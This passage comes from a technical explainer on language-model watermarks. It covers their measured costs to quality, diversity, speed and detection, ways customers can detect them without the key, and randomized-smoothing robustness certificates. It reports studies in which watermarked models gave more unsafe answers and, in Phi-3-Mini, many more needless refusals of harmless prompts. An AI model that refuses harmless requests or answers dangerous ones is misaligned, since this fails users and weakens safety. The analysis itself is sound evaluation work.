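In the first test, EXP-Edit looks harmless, scoring slightly above the unwatermarked model, while KGW clearly lowers quality. In the second test, EXP-Edit deviates more than KGW on all five of the benchmark's measures, which cover summarization and translation.

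The two columns measure different things. To calculate the gap, UWBench averages the 1,000 scores for each prompt, takes the absolute difference from the unwatermarked model's average for that prompt, and then averages the ten differences. Improvements therefore count as much as losses. If a watermark raised the score by 0.04 on five prompts and lowered it by 0.04 on the other five, the average quality would not change, but the gap would be 0.04.

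EXP-Edit's gap of 0.0422 therefore does not mean that its summaries were worse by that amount. KGW's gap is close to its average loss of 0.0308 in the first test, which suggests that KGW lowers quality on most prompts. EXP-Edit appears to raise quality on some prompts and lower it on others, with little effect on the average. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two tests used different numbers of prompts. These deviations would largely cancel out for a company that sends millions of different requests, but not for someone who depends on repeated answers to one question.

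Some of the gap comes from chance, since two samples from the same model never have exactly the same average. UWBench measures that part by comparing the model with a second, unwatermarked copy of itself, which gives the noise floor of 0.0026. EXP-Edit's gap is 16 times as large.

Ten prompts is still a small sample, and the benchmark's guarantee against chance findings is too weak to rule out chance as the explanation for EXP-Edit's result. For scores between −1 and 1 and this many answers, the theorem of Wu, Cui and colleagues allows a chance deviation of up to about 0.07 at 95% confidence, which is larger than that result. But this bound covers the worst case, and the low noise floor suggests that the real fluctuations are far smaller.

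An earlier experiment by Wu, Chen and colleagues provides better support, using the same kind of measure with 1,000 prompts and 100 answers to each. For summaries, Gumbel-max had a BERTScore gap of 0.0428, compared with 0.0195 for a strong biased watermark and 0.0062 between two unwatermarked models. The pattern is the same with a hundred times as many prompts, so an unlucky choice of ten prompts is unlikely to explain it.

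A provider can run this test on its own service. It should use the key and masking settings that customers will get, send each prompt many times, and compare two sets of unwatermarked answers to see how much answers vary by chance. It should also repeat the test with several keys, because one key may do well by luck on a small set of prompts. In addition to the gap, the provider should measure results that depend on several answers: the success rate of the best of four, the accuracy of a majority vote, and the number of different answers.

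### Users who find the watermark without the key

Some papers claimed that preserving the model's output distribution guarantees a watermark's secrecy. Hu and colleagues wrote that this makes it "impossible for users to discern" whether a service has a watermark. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) tested such claims as an ordinary customer would, by sending prompts and reading answers, without seeing the model's probabilities or changing its settings.

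For watermarks with a fixed list of numbers, such as EXP-Edit, they asked a model 1,000 times to continue "This is the story of" and counted how many different answers it gave, comparing only the first 50 tokens. An unwatermarked model almost never repeats itself over that length, but a watermarked one can give only as many different answers as the list has starting places. With L starting places, n requests should produce an average of L(1 − (1 − 1/L)ⁿ) different answers. For 1,000 requests, that is about 251 for a list of 256 and about 791 for a list of 2,048. The test detected the watermark at both list sizes, with p-values of at most 0.000002 on the three models in their main results. They estimated that the test would cost under $0.30 at GPT-4o's prices.

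A second test uses repeated context masking to detect the watermark. The tester asks the model to repeat an unusual string of characters and then choose between two fruits. The first request puts the context on the list of used contexts, so answers to later requests are drawn without the watermark and show the model's true preference. The tester then waits for the provider to clear the list, or uses new accounts, and collects watermarked answers. If the model's true preference is about even but one fruit dominates when the list is empty, the watermark is the likely cause. With 75 answers of each kind, the test identified all the watermarks with such a list on the same three models, with p-values below 0.02, and cost less than $0.10.

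This test is consistent with the theorem of Hu and colleagues, because the tester compares answers from before and after the list is cleared, a case the theorem does not cover. The test would not work if the list were permanent.

Gloaguen and colleagues also ran their tests on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro and found no evidence of a watermark. Each test is designed to detect one family of watermarks, so those services could still have had a watermark of another kind.

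Liu, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Can Watermarked LLMs Be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?*, developed one method for all the families they studied. They tell the model to write a fixed string such as "abcd" and then answer a question, such as naming a country with a large population. The string fills the context window, so every answer uses the same numbers. Changing the string has the same effect as changing the key. They record how the answers shift when the string changes, then check for the same shift on a second question with similar answers. In an unwatermarked model, the two shifts should be unrelated.

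Across nine models, the average similarity between the shifts was 0.03 without a watermark and 0.85 with Gumbel-max. EXP-Edit also scored 0.03, because its numbers depend on the starting place in the list, not on the string. Liu and colleagues then asked the model to begin with three randomly chosen words. Answers with the same three words had usually started at the same place in the list, so the researchers could group them by those words, which raised the similarity for EXP-Edit to 0.42. This version of the test needed at least 10,000 samples, while 1,000 were enough for the simpler one.

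Secrecy may matter less to a company that announces its watermark. The tests are still useful to its customers, because a difference that shows up in a few hundred prompts can also affect a program that sends that many.

### Two keys and what they cost

Sander and colleagues designed TextSeal to restore some of the variety lost with Gumbel-max. For each token, the software chooses between two secret keys, using the second with probability α and the first otherwise, and applies Gumbel-max with the chosen key. Gumbel-max preserves each token's original probability on average under either key, so TextSeal does too.

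Two answers use the same key at a given point with probability α² + (1 − α)², which is 0.82 at the default α of 0.1 and 0.5 at the maximum α of 0.5. In the two-token example, two draws from the same context are both B with probability 0.26 at the default and 0.20 at the maximum, compared with 0.09 for independent draws.

The longer two answers run, the more likely they are to diverge. If every token were a choice like this one, two answers would agree on each token with probability 0.92 at the default setting. They would have a 21% chance of still being identical after 20 tokens and a chance below 0.1% after 100. A user who regenerates an essay will therefore get a different one.

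Repeated answers have few chances to differ when they are short. If success depends on one choice with probability 0.3, at least one of four tries succeeds 37% of the time at the default and 48% at the maximum. More tries can't raise the chance above 51%, because two keys allow only two outcomes. Guo and colleagues saw the same weakness on the short TriviaQA questions. All ten answers were identical for 69% of questions at the default, 59% at the maximum, and 36% without a watermark.

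They also calculated that when all ten answers in a vote reach the deciding token with the same context, the variance of the vote share is 8.4 times its normal value at the default setting. Ten answers then carry about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. At the maximum setting, they carry the same information as 1.8 independent ones.

The second key also weakens detection. The detector has no record of which key was used for each token, so it calculates a score under both and adds them with weights 1 − α and α. The score under the unused key contributes only noise. For long texts, the length needed for a given chance of detection grows by a factor of 1/(α² + (1 − α)²), or 22% more text at the default and twice as much at the maximum. The denominator is the probability that two answers share a key, so lowering that probability to gain variety makes the watermark harder to detect.

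Sander and colleagues compared this method with three others on 1,000 questions, generating two answers to each question and measuring how many short word sequences the answers shared. Switching the watermark off at random for a set proportion of tokens did about as well, and slightly better where detection was strongest. The researchers chose two keys partly because the method suits software that speeds up generation by having a small model generate candidate tokens for a large model to check.

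For users who keep the best of several answers, *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) replaces Gumbel-max's fixed choice with a random draw that still depends on the key. This lets repeated answers vary, which the single-token guarantee did not cover. But it gives up that guarantee, because tokens no longer keep their exact probabilities even on average. With two possible tokens, the error reaches about 0.08 and favours the less likely one.

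### Remedies that restore independence

Some methods make the answers within one request exactly independent, but they weaken detection more. Guo and colleagues measured this on mathematics problems with answers in a fixed format, allowing 1% false alarms. With one key and no protection across answers, the detector found 51.6% of watermarked responses. When each of the ten answers had its own key, it found 33.1%, because it had to try all ten keys. With one key and a list of contexts shared by all ten answers, it found 28.6%, because only 53% of the tokens it scored carried the watermark.

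SOLO, their own method, keeps the shared list but makes repeats less common. Its context is the last two tokens plus two from further back, one from the ten positions before those and one from the twenty before that. In each stretch the software picks the token with the lowest hash value, so a small edit elsewhere in the text usually leaves the choice unchanged. Two answers that end in the same phrase usually differ further back, so they can both carry a watermark. In the same setting, SOLO raised the share of marked tokens from 53% to 68%. Across 26 combinations of model, task and format, it detected significantly more unedited responses than separate keys did in 21 cases, and more than the ordinary shared list in 20.

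The proof of independence covers only answers that a user asks for in a single request. SOLO starts each request with an empty list but uses the same key, so if a program sends the same prompt in ten separate requests, the ten answers are identical until a context repeats within them. Many programs collect samples this way, so they still have the original problem.

Liu and colleagues tried to hide a watermark from users by choosing randomly among several keys. With eight keys for a red-green watermark like KGW, the similarity in their more demanding test fell from 0.32 to 0.07, about the same as for an unwatermarked model. The detector's F1 score, which accounts for both missed texts and false alarms, fell from 0.84 to 0.70 on texts that GPT-3.5 had rewritten. The time to check one text rose from 0.045 to 0.31 seconds.

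### Quality, diversity and detection power

These trade-offs follow from how detectors work. *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* treats watermark design as an optimization problem in which the designer makes the chosen tokens' scores as high as possible without changing the model's distribution too much. The best design depends on where the designer applies the limit on that change.

One option is to limit how much the watermark changes the output distribution on average over keys, as distribution-preserving watermarks do. The designer can then make an extreme choice under one key and balance it with the opposite choice under another. Any randomness left under a single key would sometimes select a token with a lower score and weaken the signal. The best watermark of this kind is therefore deterministic, by the framework's theorem, and a fixed prompt and key always give the same text.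 Gumbel-max is an example, and its output lacks variety because maximizing the signal leaves no randomness under a single key.

The other option, which red-green watermarks use, is to limit the change under every key separately. This leaves some randomness in each draw, so repeated answers vary. But it cannot cancel one key's changes with another's, and it loses some quality on average to reach the same detection power.

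The framework's experiment tested the prediction with each watermark set so that the detector found 95% of watermarked texts at a 1% false alarm rate. Llama 3.1 8B answered 100 prompts 100 times each, in 200 tokens. Diversity was measured by the overlap in three-token sequences between answers to the same prompt, and quality by how predictable the text was to another model. At this detection power, watermarks with better quality had less diversity. Gumbel-max and a related method with a limit on average predictability had the best quality and the least diversity.

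Fixing the detection power makes the comparison fair, since any watermark can look varied if it is too weak to detect. But predictability is only a rough measure of quality. The framework also assumes that software chooses one token at a time and that the detector adds up token scores, and it does not cover cryptographic designs such as the undetectable watermark of Christ and colleagues.

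## Measure whether quality, safety behaviour and speed change

A provider that uses one key and one masking setting on its own mix of prompts still has to measure the watermark's effects in use. Evaluators often report the result of such a test as "no significant difference", but how large an effect this rules out depends on the size of the test.

### What "no significant difference" rules out

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with a watermark and another 1,000 without, and gets about 70% right each time. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or 2.05 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 4 points, either way. Even if the two scores are equal, the watermark could be lowering accuracy by up to 4 points.

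Statistical power is the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size. If the watermark lowered accuracy by 2 points, this test would find a significant difference only 16% of the time. The other 84% of the time, the evaluator would report "no significant difference" even though the watermark had lowered accuracy.

Narrowing the interval to half a point either way takes about 64,500 questions per arm, and an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of half a point takes about 132,000. Many benchmarks are far smaller, such as HumanEval, a common programming test with 164 problems. Giving both versions the same questions reduces the noise, because only the questions on which they disagree then add to it. If they disagree on 10% of questions, the interval for 1,000 questions shrinks to about 2 points either way, and narrowing it to half a point either way takes about 15,400 questions.

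An ordinary significance test assumes that there is no difference unless the data contradict this, so a small and noisy study tends to make the watermark look harmless. An equivalence test instead assumes that the difference is at least as large as a margin the evaluator fixed in advance, and the data must contradict that assumption before the evaluator can conclude that any difference is smaller. The usual procedure runs two one-sided tests, one against a loss as large as the margin and one against an equally large gain. Both tests reject at the 5% level when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

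In the example with equal scores, the 90% interval extends 3.4 points either way, so the watermark would pass with a margin of 5 points and fail with a margin of 2. The right margin depends on what is at stake. A company might accept a 2-point loss on trivia questions but not a 2-point rise in dangerous answers.

### The live trial on Gemini

The largest test of a text watermark was on Google's Gemini chatbot. Dathathri and colleagues sent a random fraction of users' queries to a model with the SynthID-Text watermark and an equal number to the same model without it. They compared the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

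Both rates are shares of the ratings that users gave, so their precision depends on the number of ratings, not the 20 million responses. The article gives neither that number nor the rates in each arm. If users rated 1% of responses and 70% of the ratings were positive, the 95% interval would be ±0.4 percentage points. If they rated 0.1%, it would be ±1.3 points. Either interval would be good evidence against a large loss of quality in ordinary conversations.

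Thumbs ratings show whether the users who rated an answer liked it, but not whether it contained a factual error they missed. A user who asks for something dangerous and gets it may give a thumbs-up, so weaker safety behaviour could look like an improvement. Harm confined to a rare type of request would also disappear in an average over all traffic. Because the trial randomised queries rather than users, it was not designed to measure the effect on someone who gets every answer from the watermarked model.

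Dathathri and colleagues also ran a controlled test in which raters compared pairs of answers that Gemma 7B, a smaller Google model, gave to 3,000 questions. The raters showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. With 3,000 pairs, the 95% interval for a net preference extends at most about 3.6 points either way, so this test also rules out a large effect on typical answers.

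### TextSeal's benchmarks and human comparisons

Sander and colleagues tested their TextSeal watermark, a two-key version of Gumbel-max, on 12 benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, knowledge and common sense. At a temperature of 0.6, Qwen 3.5-27B averaged 70.6% both with and without the watermark. At a temperature of 1, it averaged 69.1% with the watermark and 69.3% without.

Programming was an exception. The HumanEval score fell from 97.0% to 93.3% at the lower temperature and from 98.2% to 94.5% at the higher one, a drop of six problems each time. Every solution that failed only with the watermark had the same fault of using type annotations such as "List" without importing them.

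To measure how much scores vary by chance, Sander and colleagues repeated five benchmarks with five random seeds for the unwatermarked model and five secret keys for the watermarked one. The table gives the average score ± the standard deviation across the five runs.

| Benchmark | No watermark | Watermark, no context masking | Watermark with context masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (mathematics) | 41.0 ± 1.2 | 40.6 ± 1.2 | 40.8 ± 0.9 |
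| GSM8K (mathematics) | 95.9 ± 0.3 | 95.6 ± 0.3 | 95.9 ± 0.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 97.1 ± 0.9 | 97.6 ± 2.4 | 97.8 ± 0.7 |
| MBPP (programming) | 50.2 ± 0.6 | 49.8 ± 0.4 | 49.7 ± 0.6 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 87.6 ± 0.5 | 87.1 ± 1.6 | 87.8 ± 0.6 |

Averaged over keys, the HumanEval scores no longer show a loss, as expected from the single-token proof. But without masking, the HumanEval and MMLU scores varied about three times as much between keys as the unwatermarked scores varied between seeds. Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and the variation didn't increase on the other three benchmarks. Still, this suggests that some keys are worse than others for particular tasks, so a provider that uses one key gets that key's score rather than the average.

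For the human comparison, GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, answered 6,000 questions in five languages, once with the watermark and once without. Three annotators judged each pair without knowing which answer was watermarked. A majority of them preferred the watermarked answer in 643 cases and the unwatermarked one in 620. The other 4,737 pairs, or 79%, counted as ties.

The net preference favoured the watermark by 0.4 points, with a 90% interval from −0.6 to +1.4. That interval is well inside the 5-point margin that Sander and colleagues used, so the two versions passed the equivalence test. English, Chinese, Hindi and Japanese also passed separately. Arabic narrowly failed because its interval reached +5.2 points, but that end of the interval favours the watermark, so the failure is not a sign of harm.

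A 5-point margin is generous here. A majority of annotators preferred one answer in only 21% of pairs, so a net loss of 5 points would mean that they preferred the unwatermarked answer in 62% of those pairs. The interval is better evidence than passing the 5-point test, because it indicates that a net loss of more than 0.6 points is unlikely. For English alone, the limit is about 2.5 points.

In 706 of the ties, the three annotators gave three different verdicts, and in Japanese all three agreed on only 17% of pairs. Inconsistent judgements can hide a real difference, so the result concerns only the properties of the text that annotators notice.

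### Tests of truthfulness, unsafe answers and refusals

The main evidence that watermarking is not harmless comes from *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, by Verma, Phan and Trivedi. They tested Phi-3-Mini, Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B at a temperature of 1, with no watermark, with the biased red-green watermark KGW, and with Gumbel-max. GPT-4o-mini scored truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and judged whether answers were unsafe. The safety test used 3,819 prompts from collections of harmful requests. A separate set of 680 prompts tested whether the models needlessly refused harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

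All four models were less truthful with either watermark, and KGW did more damage than Gumbel-max. Safety behaviour changed in different directions:

| Model | Needless refusals, KGW | Needless refusals, Gumbel-max | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | +14.2% | +43.5% | fewer |
| Qwen2-7B | −7.0% | −9.1% | +1.2% (KGW), +3.9% (Gumbel-max) |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B | almost no change | almost no change | more |

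Phi-3-Mini gave fewer unsafe answers mainly because it refused more of everything. A test that counted only unsafe answers would have recorded an improvement.

Verma and colleagues do not state whether the percentages are relative changes or percentage points, and the difference is large. They put Phi-3-Mini's baseline at about 100 needless refusals, or 15% of the 680 prompts. The two readings then imply these totals:

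| Reading | No watermark | KGW | Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative change | 100 (15%) | 114 (17%) | 144 (21%) |
| Percentage points | 100 (15%) | 197 (29%) | 396 (58%) |

The study gives no error bars, but as a rough check, chance alone produces differences of up to about 4 points between two separate samples of 680 at this baseline. On the relative reading, the 2-point rise under KGW could easily be chance, but the 6-point rise under Gumbel-max probably isn't. On the other reading, both rises are far too large to be chance. Either way, Gumbel-max, which has the proof, changed Phi-3-Mini's refusals more than KGW, which doesn't.

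Both watermarks also increased unsafe answers from larger models, including Mistral-Small-24B and Gemma-27B. Truthfulness fell substantially in Mistral-Small-24B but hardly changed in Gemma-27B or Qwen2.5-14B. The damage was noticeable mainly at temperatures above 0.6. At lower temperatures, sampling is less random, so a watermark has less influence on the output.

Sander and colleagues also counted refusals and found a rate of 0.7% with TextSeal and 0.6% without it. Of their 6,000 question pairs, 21 drew a refusal only with the watermark and 15 only without it. The difference is not significant, but its 95% interval extends to an increase of 0.3 points, half the baseline rate. They also asked ordinary questions, which models rarely refuse, so their result doesn't contradict the findings on Phi-3-Mini, where the prompts were chosen to be near the line between answering and refusing.

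### How a distribution-preserving watermark can shift an average

Gumbel-max can change the average number of refusals, even though it is proven to preserve each token's probability when averaged over keys. An evaluator averages over prompts instead. The two averages usually agree because different prompts lead to different contexts, and each new context gives fresh pseudorandom numbers. They can differ when every prompt leads to the same context just before the token that decides whether the model refuses.

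Chat software creates such a moment at the start of every answer, because it wraps each prompt in a fixed template that ends with the same few tokens to mark the beginning of the model's turn. If the context window fits inside that ending, the first token of every answer uses the same numbers. That token often determines whether the model refuses, since refusals tend to begin with stock phrases such as "I cannot".

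Treat the first token as a choice between refusing, with probability p, and answering. Gumbel-max picks the option with the shorter waiting time, so it refuses when −ln(R_refuse)/p is less than −ln(R_answer)/(1 − p). This is the same as the condition p > U, where

U = ln(R_refuse) / (ln(R_refuse) + ln(R_answer)).

Over random keys, U is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a prompt with refusal probability p is refused under a fraction p of keys, as the proof requires. But with one key and one template, U is the same for every prompt, so the model refuses every prompt whose p is above U and answers all the others.

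Suppose that a model has a refusal probability of 0.8 on 80 of the 680 harmless prompts, 0.3 on another 120, and 0 on the rest. Ordinary sampling gives 100 refusals on average and usually between 88 and 112. With the watermark, the number depends on the key:

| U | Share of keys | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 30% | 200 |
| 0.3 to 0.8 | 50% | 80 |
| Above 0.8 | 20% | 0 |

The average over keys is still 100, but no key produces 100. Testing more prompts wouldn't help, because it would only measure the same key's threshold more precisely.

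This could explain why refusals rose in one model and fell in another, but it is an inference. Verma and colleagues do not report the window length, the number of keys or whether they used context masking. They suggest that safety-related tokens may be on KGW's disfavoured "red" list more often in some models than in others. That also depends on the key, because a pseudorandom function with a fresh key puts each token on the red list with the same probability in every model.

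The missing import line in the HumanEval tests may be another example. Models often open a code block with the same few tokens before writing a program. If those tokens fill the three-token window, the choice between starting with an import line or the function itself uses the same numbers in every problem. This would fit the identical fault in every affected solution and the larger spread between keys. It would also fit the smaller spread with masking, if the model had already opened a code block while reasoning. Sander and colleagues did not test this explanation.

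An unlucky key is a less convincing explanation for the truthfulness results, because truthfulness fell in all four of the smaller models. Chance effects should raise some scores and lower others, so a consistent fall is more likely to have a systematic cause.

Missing context masking is one possible cause of the fall in truthfulness, because repeated contexts can trap a model in a loop, and loops almost always make an answer worse. Sander and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter model write step-by-step solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems at a temperature of 1, and kept the solutions that were complete, correct and free of long repetitions. They kept 48.0% without a watermark but only 39.8% with Gumbel-max, a gap of about eight standard errors that they attribute to repetition loops. SynthID-Text (48.2%) and TextSeal (47.0%) stayed close to the baseline. Loops have more opportunity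 to develop in long solutions than in short factual answers, so they may account for only part of the fall in truthfulness.

Also, some of the Gumbel figures may come from a modified watermark that doesn't preserve the distribution at all. Verma and colleagues define Gumbel-max in the standard way, but they say they also evaluated their modified version on the same four models. They don't make clear which version produced the truthfulness and refusal results.

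Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating the safety tests with several keys, with and without masking, and with several unwatermarked runs. The five-key experiment on TextSeal has this design, but it covered only mathematics, programming and knowledge. In the example above, refusals have a standard deviation of 72 between keys, so even an average over 20 keys would have a standard error of 16. A provider has an easier task because it only needs to test the key it plans to use, with its own chat template, and can choose another key if refusals change too much.

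### Choosing the best of several answers

Verma and colleagues propose to repair the damage by generating several watermarked answers and returning the one rated highest by a reward model, a separate model trained to predict which answers people prefer. When they generated four answers, truthfulness matched or exceeded the unwatermarked level in every model they tested. Unsafe answers and needless refusals generally fell too, and detection of the watermark hardly changed.

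Their theory assumes that reward scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The better of two answers then scores 0.56σ above the mean on average, so two answers are enough to recover any average loss smaller than that. The gain grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of answers, so they recommend two to four.

Perplexity, a measure of fluency based on how well a language model predicts a text, is a poor substitute for the reward model. Choosing the answer with the lowest perplexity did not improve reward scores under KGW at all, so an evaluator who measures only perplexity could miss a change in safety behaviour.

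The method needs answers that differ, so it uses the randomized version of Gumbel-max and loses the distribution-preserving guarantee. With two possible tokens, one that should have probability 0.9 has 0.816 instead. By the same formula, a token that should have 0.99 has 0.963, so the model picks the unlikely alternative 3.7% of the time instead of 1%. Over 20 such choices in a passage, the chance that the model picks the likely token every time falls from 82% to 47%.

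Choosing the answer with the highest reward changes the distribution again, and it would improve an unwatermarked model too. Comparing the best of four watermarked answers with a single ordinary answer therefore shows that the product can regain its former quality, but not that the watermark leaves quality unchanged. Under the assumptions of Verma and colleagues, if both models return the best of the same number of answers, the watermarked one remains worse by the original loss. Generating two answers roughly doubles the computation, although a server can produce them in parallel.

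### Time per token and length of answers

Choosing a watermarked token adds little time. Dathathri and colleagues measured 15.527 milliseconds per token for Gemma 7B without a watermark and 15.615 with a 30-layer tournament, an increase of 0.57%. Sander and colleagues measured increases of at most 0.3% for TextSeal on models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, and up to 1.1% for a 10-layer tournament.

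These figures leave out changes in the length of the output. In the 6,000-question test of TextSeal, GPT-OSS-20B averaged 207 reasoning tokens without the watermark and 240 with it, an increase of 16%. The final answers were about the same length, so total output rose by about 10%. At that rate, generating the extra tokens would take far more time than the watermark's calculations.

Sander and colleagues think the increase is probably due to sampling variance, but their results make this unlikely. They limited reasoning to 2,000 tokens, so with these averages the standard deviation can't exceed about 650. The standard error of the difference is then at most 12 tokens, and the gap of 33 tokens is almost three standard errors even in the worst case. Reasoning also became longer in all five languages, by between 5% in Japanese and 28% in Arabic and Hindi.

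Loops are a possible cause, since this test did not use context masking. The whole increase could be explained if fewer than 2% of answers ran on to the 2,000-token limit. The single fixed key is another possible cause. A provider should therefore compare total time and token count per answer, as well as time per token.

### Speculative sampling

A larger potential drawback involves speculative sampling, a common way to speed up language models. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large target model checks them all at once, which is faster than generating them one by one. If a proposed token has probability Q under the draft model and P under the target model, the software accepts it with probability P/Q, or always if P is larger than Q. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens that are more probable under the target model than under the draft model.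 The output then has exactly the target model's distribution.

The acceptance rate is 1 minus the total variation distance between the target and draft models' distributions. Suppose the target model gives tokens A and B probability 1/2 each, while the draft model gives A and C probability 1/2 each. The software always accepts A and never accepts C, so it accepts half of the draft model's proposals.

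If both models now use Gumbel-max with the same pseudorandom numbers, and the output must be exactly the token that the watermarked target model would choose, the proposal is right only when both models choose A. They both choose A when its pseudorandom number is the highest of the three tokens' numbers, and the probability of that is 1/3. The acceptance rate therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/3, which slows generation.

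The software could keep the ordinary acceptance rule instead. Some output tokens would then carry the draft model's watermark and others the target model's. The detector can't distinguish them, so the signal is weaker. Dathathri and colleagues offer both options for SynthID-Text, one that protects detection and one that protects speed. They tested the faster option with Gemma 2B as the draft model and Gemma 7B as the target, and the acceptance rate was very similar with and without the watermark.

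Hu and Huang proved in 2024 that no method can always achieve the highest acceptance rate while giving every token exactly its watermarked distribution. He, Li and colleagues got around this result in *Improving the Trade-off Between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency* (2026) by measuring watermark strength on a continuous scale. They define strength as the entropy of the model's distribution minus the average entropy that remains once the key is known. A watermark is strongest when the key leaves no randomness, as with Gumbel-max.

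Strength determines how much text an ideal detector needs. For a false-alarm probability of 1%, the number of tokens is roughly ln(100) divided by the strength per token. When a model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3, Gumbel-max has a strength of 0.61 and needs about 8 tokens, while a one-layer tournament has a strength of 0.057 and needs about 81. Real detectors need more because they don't know the model's probabilities.

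Ordinary speculative sampling reduces the watermark's strength because it uses a truly random draw to accept or reject each proposal. He and colleagues replace that draw with another pseudorandom number calculated from the key. They prove that each token keeps its original probability on average over keys, and that the acceptance rate and the watermark's strength are both at their maximum. The proof requires that the key completely determine the watermark's choice of token, which is true of Gumbel-max but true of a tournament only in the limit of infinitely many layers.

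In their experiments, a 68-million-parameter Llama model drafted tokens for a 7-billion-parameter one, and Gemma 2B drafted for Gemma 7B. The new method closely matched ordinary speculative sampling in the number of tokens accepted per step. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it detected more watermarked texts of the same length than the earlier approach did. The detector uses the acceptance number to estimate which model supplied each token. Because this estimate is sometimes wrong, the detection rate was somewhat lower than that of an ideal detector that is always given the source, although the gap was small at 200 tokens.

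TextSeal handles the problem by using one of its two keys for accepted proposals and the other for replacements. In tests with Qwen 3.5 models, which draft their own tokens using extra prediction layers, the watermark did not change the acceptance rate, which was between 29% and 46%. Detection was slightly weaker than without speculative sampling.

The method of He and colleagues reduces the variety between repeated answers, which acceptance rates and detection scores don't measure. A random acceptance draw helps make repeated answers differ. In this method the key determines that draw as well, so regenerating an answer gives the same lack of variety as with plain Gumbel-max.

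## Read a robustness certificate and count its cost

A certificate from randomized smoothing applies to the smoothed classifier, which is slower than the original model and usually less accurate on ordinary images.

### From noisy copies to a certified radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the formula behind these certificates. Their program starts with any "base" classifier and proceeds in four steps:

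1. It makes 100 copies of the image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and runs the base classifier on each copy. The most common answer becomes the candidate class.
2. It runs the base classifier on another 100,000 noisy copies and counts the votes for that class.
3. From the count, it calculates p, a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets that class. The bound holds with 99.9% confidence.
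4. If p is above 1/2, it returns the class and the certified radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise it abstains.

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. Suppose σ is 0.5 and about 90,300 of the 100,000 copies get the candidate class. Then p is 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, and the certified radius is 0.64.

The radius is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). An attacker limited to a radius of 1 can change one value from black to white, or 1,000 values by 8 of the 255 brightness levels each. A standard ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values, so a radius of 0.64 spread evenly over all of them changes each by less than half a level.

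Certified radii can be compared only when the images have the same pixel scale and resolution. Cohen and colleagues show that doubling an image's height and width can double the certified radius, because averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise. But the larger image has four times as many values, so the permitted change per value stays the same.

### Why the formula works

An attacker who changes the image also moves the cloud of noisy copies around it. After a small change, the new cloud still overlaps the original, so a class that won easily in the original can't lose all its votes. The proof gives the most votes it could lose.

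The attacker benefits most if the base classifier gives the original class to exactly those noisy images that become rarer after the move. The ratio between the two clouds' densities depends only on how far an image lies along the direction of the move. The worst-case classifier therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction, with the original class on the near side and another class on the far side. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about the best way to tell two distributions apart.

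If the original class has probability p, the boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) away from the image. Moving the image a distance d towards the boundary changes the class's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). This stays above 1/2 while d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), which is the certified radius. In the example, a change of 0.3 leaves the class with at least 75% of the votes, and a change of 0.64 could bring it down to 50%.

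The theorem needs no information about the base classifier except p. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, add that each output must be independent of earlier inputs and outputs. When there are two classes, no formula can certify a larger radius from p alone. But a particular network may be much more robust than its certificate indicates. Cohen and colleagues construct a classifier whose smoothed decision never changes, even though its certified radius is arbitrarily close to zero.

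With more than two classes, the program can also use an upper bound on the runner-up's probability. The radius is then σ/2 times the difference between Φ⁻¹ of the top class's lower bound and Φ⁻¹ of the runner-up's upper bound. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that this version can certify an image even when no class has a majority. With σ at 0.5 and bounds of 0.45 and 0.20, the radius is 0.18, while the simpler formula can't certify the image.

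### What the theorem never denied

A certified decision is stable within the radius but can still be wrong. *Position* gives the example of a classifier that chooses the same class with probability 0.75 for every image. Every image gets a certificate with a radius of 0.67σ, but most of the decisions are wrong.

A certificate also cannot show that an image is free of tampering. If an attacker alters a photograph before the program receives it, the program may certify the wrong class for the altered version. The guarantee protects the original photograph only if the smoothed classifier labels it correctly and the change is smaller than the original's certified radius.

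Cohen and colleagues' theorem can therefore hold even if certification lowers accuracy on clean images, lowers it more for some classes than for others, often results in abstentions, and takes thousands of model runs per decision. Any of these would refute a claim that certification has no downsides, but that claim isn't part of the theorem.

### The sampling ceiling and the running time

Even if every noisy copy gets the same class, the program can't conclude that p is 1. A class with probability p wins all n votes with probability pⁿ, so with 99.9% confidence the best available lower bound is 0.001^(1/n). For 100,000 copies this is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.81σ. More copies raise the ceiling slowly:

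| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image with 100,000 copies on a consumer graphics card. They tested 500 of the 50,000 images in the validation set. At that speed, the full set would have taken 64 days.

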